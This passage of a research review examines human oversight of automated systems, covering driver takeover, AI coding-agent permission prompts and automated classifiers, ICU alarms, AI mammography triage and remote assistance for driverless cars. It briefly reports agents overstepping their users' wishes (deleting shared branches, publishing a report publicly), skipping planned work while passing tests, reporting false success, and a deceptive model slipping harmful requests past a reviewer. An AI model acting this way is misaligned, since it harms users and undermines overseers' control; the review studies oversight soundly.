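This fits a broader theory that Engström, Bärgman and Nilsson (2018) apply to driving in *Great expectations*. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and tries to reduce any mismatch between the prediction and the input. Someone who expects the car to stop for an obstacle experiences a mismatch only when the car fails to stop, and by then most of the time budget may be gone.

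*Do you trust me?* (2023) describes a study in which people spent a couple of hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself but was controlled by an experimenter in the back seat. When a hazard suddenly appeared, the car avoided it, and most participants let it do so. The paper infers from this inaction, not from a questionnaire, that they trusted the system. Their inaction was harmless because the manoeuvre worked, but it would cause a crash in the first moments of a failed manoeuvre.

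Clear instructions about the car's limits did not prevent the crashes on the test track, perhaps because people can accept that a car may fail some day without expecting it to fail now. Experiencing a failure helped only briefly in *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), a simulator study of *conditional automation*, which lets drivers do other things until the car asks them to take over. Drivers monitored the car more when the drive was riskier. After a failure, their trust dropped immediately but fully recovered, and they stopped the extra monitoring as soon as the failure ended.

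Experience on real roads may teach people more specific expectations. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance. They often switched the automation off because they anticipated a failure, for example in bad weather, near objects on the road, or where lanes merged. Most were men whom Nordhoff had recruited through online communities, so they may know much more about the system than other owners. Even they can anticipate failures only in circumstances they have learned to distrust. Victor and colleagues recommend that designers either avoid relying on the driver altogether or make it unmistakable that the driver must lead and share control.

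### Failures without a warning

Nearly all measured takeover times start from an alarm. De Winter and colleagues calculated that participants received a takeover request in 93% of the cases that Zhang and colleagues had collected. These measurements apply to failures that the automation recognises, such as reaching the end of a mapped area. But a car that mistakes a truck for open sky does not detect a failure, so it sounds no alarm. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* calls a failure *silent* when the car gives the driver no explicit alert.

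A silent failure still has a time budget, but no alarm marks its start. The driver must first notice the failure, and if they never do, there is no takeover time to measure. Experiments with alarms therefore skip noticing the failure, the step that the earlier research on vigilance and complacency found most difficult. De Winter and colleagues cite records of real test vehicles in which people started about three-quarters of nearly 160,000 switches to manual control, so the trained drivers usually acted before the car prompted them.

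Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns after silent automation failures*, tested whether drivers would notice a subtle failure. ("NDRTs" are tasks unrelated to driving.) Thirty people rode in a motion simulator at 70 mph while reading words on roadside signs. At times, the automation switched off and turned the steering wheel by 0.2 degrees, so the car began to drift. No alarm sounded, but a small dashboard display changed. On one of the two drives, participants also had to find arrows on a touchscreen.

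Every driver eventually noticed all twelve failures, though during the touchscreen task they took longer to notice and left their lane more often. This result is favourable, but the experimenters had told drivers to expect failures, one happened every one to three minutes, and the roadside signs gave drivers a reason to keep looking up. The study shows that people can feel or see a slight drift when they know it may come, but it did not test how often an owner would notice the first drift in a year, or whether they would notice soon enough with a truck in the next lane. In another simulator study, the three drivers who took longest to look up after a silent failure all hit the hazard.

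Some silent failures produce no drift either. *Under pressure* describes Tesla vehicles whose turn signals sometimes failed in automated mode because of a fault in the screen. A driver could have watched the road perfectly without noticing. Supervisors also have to discover the failure themselves when a chemical plant's alarm relies on the faulty sensor, or when an AI agent confidently reports success after changing the wrong file. More time would help in these cases only if the supervisor also had an independent way to see what had happened.

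### Losing track of the situation

In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris gave people a car-navigation task with varying degrees of help from an expert system. The system then failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had relied on full automation had poorer situation awareness and took longer to decide. They still perceived the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant. Keeping people more involved in the decisions reduced this loss of awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from working out a decision to passively receiving one.

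A display full of correct data may not keep a supervisor ready. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022) notes that drivers can lose situation awareness when they use the car's entertainment system or when their minds wander during a monotonous drive. Regaining it takes time that a sudden failure may not allow. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier review's figure of about 27 seconds for recovering from another task before taking over. Because the figure is secondhand, it deserves less weight than the measured takeover times, but it refers to mental recovery rather than the time needed to get hands back on the controls.

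More frequent failures may not stop supervisors' minds from wandering. For *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018), Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian asked sixteen people to supervise an autopilot steering a drone around obstacles. The autopilot chose the wrong way around in 40% of cases on one day and 7% on another. Participants trusted the worse autopilot less and found it more demanding, but their thoughts strayed to unrelated matters about equally often on both days. On average, such thoughts made up 30% of their reports in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in mind wandering between the two days.

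### Displays of confidence and intention

If supervisors can't follow everything, a display might show them when to pay attention. Helldin and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 59 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group saw a continuous indication of how well the car could cope. These drivers took control faster than the others when they needed to, although they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less, which the researchers considered more realistic. The display apparently let them save their attention for when the car was less able to cope.

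A display also takes up some of the attention it is meant to direct. In 2019, Kunze and colleagues showed drivers a car's uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number beside it. Drivers looked up more when uncertainty rose and took over more safely, but they reported a higher workload and did worse on their other task. That is acceptable when the other task is a game, but it would be a more serious problem for someone who supervises several machines, because the other task would be the rest of their job.

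The content of a message also affects how people drive. Koo and colleagues (2015) tested spoken explanations in a simulated car that could brake by itself. People drove worse when the car announced only what it was doing ("The car is braking"). They drove better and liked the message more when it gave only the reason ("Obstacle ahead"). They drove most safely when they heard both messages, but they also had more negative feelings, so a designer who relied on drivers' preferences would have chosen a less safe message.

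Seeing how a system works can make people worse at catching its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Participants who could see how the model calculated each price were less able to notice and correct its large errors than those who saw only the result, seemingly because they had too much information to take in. This was an online task without time pressure, so an overseer with seconds to decide might find the same detail even less useful.

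Confidence displays have another weakness: they can show high confidence when the system is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers without a display miss 30% of failures. With one, they miss 10% of the failures it marks as uncertain but 60% of the rest, because they relax when it shows high confidence. If the display marks 90% of failures, drivers miss 15% overall, half as many as without it. If it marks 40%, they miss 40%, which is worse than having no display. In this example, the display helps only if it marks more than 60% of failures. A designer can't estimate that share from drivers' opinions of the display, and has to test the display on failures that the system did not recognise.

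A system can also be too cautious. Saghafian and colleagues, who reviewed twelve articles on oversight, cite work on collision-avoidance systems suggesting that needless interventions can make drivers less vigilant. If a system often reports low confidence and then copes well, its supervisor learns to ignore the reports. The review also cites work suggesting that warnings by touch may direct attention better than sounds or images in a semi-automated car, although a vibration can't easily convey what is wrong.

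### What an overseer needs to see

Supervisors of any automatic system benefit most from knowing what it is about to do, because they can compare that with the situation before any harm occurs. If the car in the worked example had shown at 100 metres that it planned to keep its speed, the driver would not have had to wait for it to miss its usual braking point. Such a display works only if it comes from the same plan that controls the car and the driver has time to read it.

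They also need to know how sure the system is, and preferably why. "Lane markings unclear" is more useful to a driver than "71% confident" because it shows where to look. Saghafian and colleagues list questions users should be able to answer, including why the system chose one action over another, when it fails, and how to correct it. Operators can learn some of this in training, which leaves the screen free for whatever is unusual that day.

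Changes matter because a supervisor who looks up after ten minutes can't compare the present state with an earlier one they didn't see. In the imagined chemical plant, a display of the cooling valve's position over the last few hours would have shown the clog developing long before the temperature rose. The operator would then have had hours to respond instead of a few minutes. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a short list of the files it has altered since the user last looked, though how users interpret such information when they approve actions is a separate question.

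A supervisor needs to know what they can still undo and for how long. Drivers can usually see how much road is left, but an operator may not know when a reaction will become impossible to stop, and someone using an agent may not know whether a deleted file has a backup. With ten minutes left, a supervisor can look for the cause first, but if they have only ten seconds, they should stop the process before investigating.

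## People approving the actions of AI agents

A coding agent such as Claude Code works in a loop. If a user asks it to fix a login page, it reads the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and decides from the results what to do next, often for dozens of steps. A permission prompt interrupts this loop to show the user a command before it runs. The user can allow the command once, refuse it, or turn off prompts for commands of that kind.

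Agents ask for approval of only some actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code can read and search files without asking because this changes nothing. OpenAI's agent, Codex, can also edit files and run commands inside a *sandbox*, a walled-off part of the computer, but asks before reaching outside it, for example to use the network.

The prompts let users stop an agent that is about to do more than they wanted. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and it tried to delete the one with the most similar name. A user who reads such a prompt is well placed to object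 because they know what they meant.

But the text of a command may not reveal what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative; a few reports involved both. Reports of mishaps leave out the occasions when a prompt worked, so they can't show how often people catch a bad command.

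### Training a program to take over the blocking

Researchers had people block a machine's actions one at a time well before coding agents existed. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted a program to learn video games by trial and error without a single catastrophic mistake. In *Pong*, a bat-and-ball game, they defined a catastrophe as the bat going near the bottom of the screen. One of the researchers watched a slowed-down game for about four hours and blocked every move that would have led there. The team then trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over with the game at full speed.

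The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*. In *Road Runner*, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, it cut the death rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An earlier version had failed after 16 million frames, when the game-playing program learned to score more by dying in a corner of the screen that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames that the person had labelled and spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes. The retrained Blocker let through a twentieth as many deaths.

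Human time limited how far the method could go. Saunders and colleagues estimated it as

*human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training*

For *Pong*, the human's time came to 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempted catastrophes, or about four and a half hours. Attempts were frequent because the untrained program kept trying the forbidden move. Once it had learned to avoid the move, only about one observation in 100,000 was an attempted catastrophe. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching. For a game with more places to explore, the researchers estimated at least a year.

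A person supervising a good coding agent is in a similar position, since nearly all of the agent's commands are harmless. But that person is usually also trying to finish a project, whereas Saunders and colleagues' overseer had nothing else to do.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people use permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because the experimenters had changed only the displayed text.

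The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but it could also come from testers learning that the prompts were nearly always harmless. Some of it may come from differences between testers, since those who approve quickly get through more prompts. Detection was already poor at the start of a session, so more breaks would not have brought testers close to the classifier.

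Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it's unclear whether they failed to recognise danger or were reluctant to refuse. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, their sensitivity was about 0.8, and catching 84% of the dangerous commands would have meant refusing more than half of the harmless ones. This calculation assumes that people look at every prompt, but many testers probably approved without reading. If so, asking them to be stricter would achieve little unless it also made them read.

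### How much the person adds to the classifier

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

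The classifier missed 116 commands, and people caught 6 of those, or about 5%. Using both safeguards would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 stopped by the classifier alone, raising coverage from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding the classifier to human review would have raised coverage from 13.6% to 89.6%.

If people and the classifier had failed independently, people would have caught 13.6% of the classifier's misses, or about 16 commands. They caught fewer than half that many. If we treat each tester as a separate trial, this gap is too large to be chance, so some commands seem to have been hard for both. But people added little mainly because they caught little overall. Even with full independence, the two together would have stopped only 90.5%.

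A ratio of miss rates, like the one Ghanem proposed for reviewers of AI-written software, would hide this. The testers missed 95% of the commands that the classifier missed and 85% of those it caught, so the ratio is only about 1.1. With 85% as the denominator, the ratio couldn't exceed about 1.2 even if the testers had missed every command that the classifier missed, so their misses would look almost independent of the classifier's either way.

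The 5% estimate is also uncertain. With 6 catches in 116, the true share could be from about 2% to 11%. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few, most of the classifier's misses could have come from one or two of them, and another set of commands might give a different overlap.

The test may also have left out the cases where human approval is most useful. Anthropic had earlier tried the classifier on 52 real actions that went beyond what a user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The real user knows whether they agreed, but a paid tester working on an assigned task has fewer intentions of their own to compare with the command. People working on their own projects might therefore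 catch more of what the classifier misses. The 52 actions can't be used to estimate how many more, because Anthropic chose them partly from cases where an employee had refused the action.

Other features of the test could have made people look worse or better than they are. The environment was unfamiliar, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real one may look like sensible problem-solving. Each tester faced only one dangerous prompt, so the results don't show whether a few people are consistently careful or many are occasionally careful. The study also didn't test harm that builds up over several innocent-looking commands. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions.

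Records from real use support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work.

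Simon Willison, a software developer who commented on the results, agreed that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a company's customers depend on. The study neither supports nor contradicts this advice, because nobody in it did this kind of review, which is a different task from answering the fiftieth prompt of the day.

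### Approval fatigue and standing permissions

*Approval fatigue* happens when people answer so many prompts that they stop paying attention to them. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code doesn't show how common it is, because most commands are harmless.

Users' settings are better evidence, because they show people arranging not to be asked. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python".

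An approval prompt can make an agent less safe if it annoys someone into switching off all the other prompts. Auto mode is designed to prevent this by setting aside the broadest rules, so that the commands they covered go to the classifier again.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of being faster.

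About three-quarters of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56% said they would never grant an agent full administrator access. Saving attention for risky requests is sensible, but people have to recognise them at a glance, and commands such as "python3 setup.py" give little indication of risk. The survey also relies on people's own accounts. Almost half said they read carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers stopped a clearly dangerous command. Although the two groups were different, the gap is a good reason not to measure oversight with a questionnaire.

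People can do much better when the requests are few and easy to understand. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94% of the necessary actions.

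That is more than four times the detection rate in Anthropic's test, but the experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason. Yan described each action in plain language, including the money or people involved, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. The session also ended after 18 decisions. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 30 of 34 participants allowed the assistant to call the airport, and some might have been happy for it to do so.

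Yan also tested whether people could avoid repeated prompts by setting rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then blocked only about 40% of the overreach, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test this. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

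### Replacing the user's approval with automated review

AI companies have started to give routine approvals to another program. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A human reviewer usually sees the agent's explanations along with its commands. The auto mode classifier sees the commands and the user's messages but not the explanations, so a persuasive but wrong explanation can't influence its decision.

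OpenAI uses a second agent for the same purpose. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused 7. After 4 of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

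Under manual approval, the user would have answered 720 prompts, which takes an hour at five seconds each. A user who spent five minutes on each of the three remaining cases would finish in 15 minutes and could look into each one properly.

Whether users would make good decisions in those cases is less certain. For one group in Yan's experiment, a model handled eight of the necessary actions and referred the other ten actions, including every overreaching one, to the participant. Participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. An automated reviewer that refers a problem to a person therefore provides only as much protection as that person does, unless it refuses the action by default.

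The user also never sees the actions that the reviewer wrongly approves. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, so about a tenth would have gone ahead without a person checking them. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their system doesn't guarantee security. It checks only requests to leave the sandbox, and a deceptive model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. Users depend on other protections against these failures, such as tight limits on what the agent can access and a way to undo its changes.

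### Reviewing the plan

Many coding agents can write a plan before they change anything. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual commands, so they seem to take plans more seriously. This may be because a plan appears once, before the work starts, and describes the task in terms the user can compare with what they wanted. Users also find something to correct in plans fairly often, which gives them a reason to keep reading them. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, 11 of whom preferred to check in at important milestones rather than face constant interruptions.

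But people may also reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong library or leaves out a feature. Even if 39% of plans were faulty and users rejected 39%, they could be rejecting exactly the faulty ones, or choosing at random and missing most of them. The rate also differs between products. In another deployed system, engineers approved 82% of plans. Only a test with planted mistakes could show whether plan review catches dangerous mistakes.

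Interviews suggest that plan review can become a habit too. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or just approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result later. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of agents used as everyday assistants, found that people easily put too much trust in a plan that merely seems plausible.

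Felder and colleagues then built a tool that marks a plan's assumptions, lets users comment on particular parts and lists tests for the finished work. Sixteen developers used it for one task and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for another. With the tool, they made more requests about how the software should behave (15 compared with 7) and about tests and evidence (20 compared with 6). They also spent longer on review and revision (18 minutes compared with 8). They felt more in control and more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did no better on a short comprehension quiz. A tool that increases confidence without increasing understanding could make oversight worse. The study can't show whether this tool did, because the researchers didn't plant errors in the plans.

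Agents also don't always follow the plan. When Felder and colleagues had the agents carry out the accepted plans, the agents kept 31 of the 33 commitments that developers had added with the tool, but only 11 of the 18 added with the ordinary plan mode. One agent finished only the server side of its task and left out the planned web and mobile changes, yet its work passed all the researchers' tests of the required behaviour.

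This is a problem for people who rely on the plan instead of checking the work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' company, Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Several trusted the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

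Passing tests can mislead people who review an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily identified the defect when it caused a visible failure, but when the checks passed anyway, they often missed it and remained confident. Some never ran a test that could have revealed the problem, and others saw the evidence but misread it. Like drivers whose automation fails without an alarm, they had to notice the failure without any obvious reason to look for one.

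Plan review can't catch dangerous actions that an agent improvises after its plan fails. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A user reviewing the original plan would have approved only an internal upload. Plan review is probably the better use of a person's attention when the main risk is that the agent has misunderstood the task, but improvised actions still need a check.

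### Redesigning agents around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues agree that users can't do the oversight job they now have, but blame the way companies build and deploy agents. They think developers should give the overseer's needs as much weight as the agent's capabilities. If they are right, Anthropic's 13.6% comes from a badly designed task and is weak evidence of how well people could oversee an agent under better conditions.

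Some of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals would change how users decide whether to approve an action. Users could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which would make them less likely to adopt its mistakes. At high-stakes points, the agent could ask the user what assumption the approval depends on. It could also finish a logical unit of work before presenting the changes, so that the user can judge related actions together. Mitchell and colleagues want programs to check whatever doesn't require human judgement, so they don't object to automated review as such.

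Other proposals are for employers, who would rotate overseers, have them practise the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for the volume of output they approve. Employers would also plant known errors and give overseers who miss them a break or retraining. They could also monitor whether people keep approving at the same rate while spending less time on each review. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of overseeing well.

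They also worry that if a company trains an agent by treating each approval as a sign of good work, tired users' approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make the next user less careful. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and gives no evidence that it has happened. The risk is still a reason to compare approvals with an independent measure of quality before training on them.

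One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a sequence that is still unfolding. Another objection is that clearer explanations and better logs will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people often don't read explanations closely, and that no interface can prevent fatigue in a long session or give overseers expertise they lack.

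Hardly anyone has tested these redesigns on dangerous actions, which is the most serious problem. Yan's rules were thoughtfully designed to give users more control, but people who used them allowed more overreach. Reviews done with Felder and colleagues' tool were more detailed but took more than twice as long, which users who already switch off prompts to save seconds may not accept. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

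Anthropic's study compared its classifier with only one form of human review, and probably a poor one. A fairer test of Mitchell and colleagues' position would run the same classifier for two groups of users, give one group ordinary approval prompts and the other a redesigned review, and plant actions that the classifier is likely to wrongly classify as authorised. If the redesigned review caught substantially more than 5% of the classifier's misses without many needless refusals, it might be worth the extra time.

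## Workload records from hospitals, screening programmes and driverless-car fleets

In most of the experiments, researchers set how many decisions people faced and how many of them mattered. At work, these numbers depend on the machine's settings, the size of the staff and what goes wrong that day. Records from hospitals and driverless-car fleets give some idea of the load, which is sometimes more than anyone could handle and may at other times be so light that staff struggle to stay alert.

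### Alarms in intensive care

A bedside monitor in an intensive care unit tracks measures such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. According to *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, the monitor sounds a tone or shows a message when any measure stays outside its limits for a few seconds. Ventilators and drug pumps have their own alarms.

*Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* reports 600,452 monitor alarms in 31 days in a unit with about 20 occupied beds. That is about 41 alarms per bed per hour, or one somewhere in the unit every four or five seconds. Staff acted on 5% of them, about two per bed per hour. Nearly half of the alarms they did not act on concerned arterial blood pressure.

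Other counts differ widely. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, recorded only about 11 alarms an hour in a coronary care unit. Units have different patients and settings, and some counts may include messages that appear on a screen without a sound. But most studies have found that the great majority of alarms need no response. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* puts the share that need one at less than 23%. It uses an international standard under which an alarm is *actionable* if someone should intervene within a set time to prevent harm. The 5% figure is slightly different because it is the share of alarms that staff acted on. The other 95% would include any alarms they wrongly ignored, so the audit can't show how many emergencies they missed.

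*Alarm fatigue* happens when people hear so many needless alarms that they respond late, badly or not at all. According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time reacting to alarms. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that nurses ignore some alarms and inappropriately turn off others. It also reports that the US Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, a US hospital accreditor, have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue.

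Removing alarms can make patients safer because needless alarms take attention away from real ones. If a nurse took 30 seconds to check each alarm, one patient's monitor would take up 20 minutes of every hour at the audited unit's rate, including 19 minutes on needless alarms. If the unit removed 90% of the needless alarms, about six alarms an hour would remain. Checking them would take three minutes, leaving the nurse more time to respond to the real ones. One in three would be real instead of one in twenty, so the nurse would also have more reason to respond quickly.

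Many needless alarms have ordinary causes. *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management* reports that staff often leave the limits at the manufacturer's presets or keep those of the previous shift, and that they set off false alarms when they turn a patient or clear an airway. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* gives alarms for brief dips in blood oxygen as an example of correct alarms that need no response. A unit can reduce these alarms by fitting the limits to each patient, pausing alarms during care, and slightly lengthening the delay before the monitor sounds.

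Each of these changes can hide a real emergency. A wider limit may miss a slow decline, a delay uses up part of the time budget, and someone may forget to switch a paused alarm back on. Suppose staff respond in time to 80% of real emergencies, and new settings silence the alarm for one in ten. Staff would then have to respond in time to 89% of the rest to do as well as before.

To find out whether reducing alarms has made a unit safer, the unit would also have to count how often staff noticed a deteriorating patient too late, before and after the change. A lower alarm count isn't enough evidence, since switching off every monitor would also lower it.

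### Sorting breast X-rays by risk

Breast screening provides much better evidence on what happens when people stop giving every case the same attention. Screening radiologists read hundreds of images a week (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In Sweden's standard procedure, two radiologists read every X-ray. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which AI first gave each X-ray a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read X-rays scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The AI also helped the radiologists interpret the images.

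Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with figures from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings, and sensitivity here means the share of all cancers that screening found.

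| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women (calculated from the rows above) | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The saving is about what the sorting rule should produce. If a tenth of women score 10, radiologists do 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, which is 45% fewer.

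Radiologists found more cancers without raising more false alarms, so they had not simply become more willing to report one. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed only to show that they were no more common. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, and sensitivity would still have risen to about 78% if interval cancers had stayed at the standard group's rate. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused trouble, although most were small and invasive, which suggests that finding them early was useful.

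The new risk is in the X-rays that only one person reads. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gave AI scores to 949 cancers that two radiologists had found at screening. Of the 69 that scored below 10, 21 had been flagged by only one radiologist. A single reader chosen at random from the two would miss about half of those 21, or about 10 of the 949 cancers. This loss is small compared with the trial's gain, but the estimate assumes that a single reader searches as carefully as before.

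That may be optimistic because of the prevalence effect. If the Norwegian shares held in a programme that finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women, about one woman in 22 with a score of 10 would have a cancer that radiologists could find, compared with one in 2,500 with a lower score. A reader who sees a lower score therefore has good reason to expect no cancer. The trial's overall result includes any lapses in attention this caused in its first years, but readers might relax further after working this way for longer.

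Better AI may not remove this risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that an update raised the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. The update helped with cancers that radiologists were already finding, much like the aid that was better on easy cancers in Strigini and colleagues' example.

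The sorting can also drift. When British screening services tried Google's system at 12 sites, the images differed enough from earlier ones that the threshold had to be reset, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. If scores drifted downwards after launch, more cancers would go to a single reader, and managers might notice only a welcome fall in workload.

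### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Driverless-car companies employ remote assistants who give guidance when a car requests it, for example on how to get round a blocked lane. In February 2026, the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. All seven replied by letter, including Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks. They all refused to disclose how often staff step in to help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

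Waymo was more open about its staffing. *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet provides 400,000 rides a week, so each assistant covers about 34 rides an hour. If each ride produced one ten-second request, an assistant would be busy for less than six minutes an hour. If each ride produced five 20-second requests, the assistant would be busy for 57 minutes. The request rate is missing, so it is unclear whether the job is mostly waiting or almost impossible.

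Some assistants could wait a long time between alerts. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's get a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. The vehicle alerts them, so they don't have to watch for a rare signal as Mackworth's participants did. But an assistant who has been idle for an hour may have to make sense of an unfamiliar street within seconds.

The effect of a slow answer depends on what the vehicle does while it waits. Waymo states in its letter that its cars keep driving themselves, that they usually resolve the question before anyone answers, and that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Motional's cars typically stop safely and request help. If nobody answered one of Aurora's trucks, it would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's staff can also drive a stuck car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. All these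 companies make the vehicle responsible for avoiding collisions, so a late answer should cause a delay rather than a crash.

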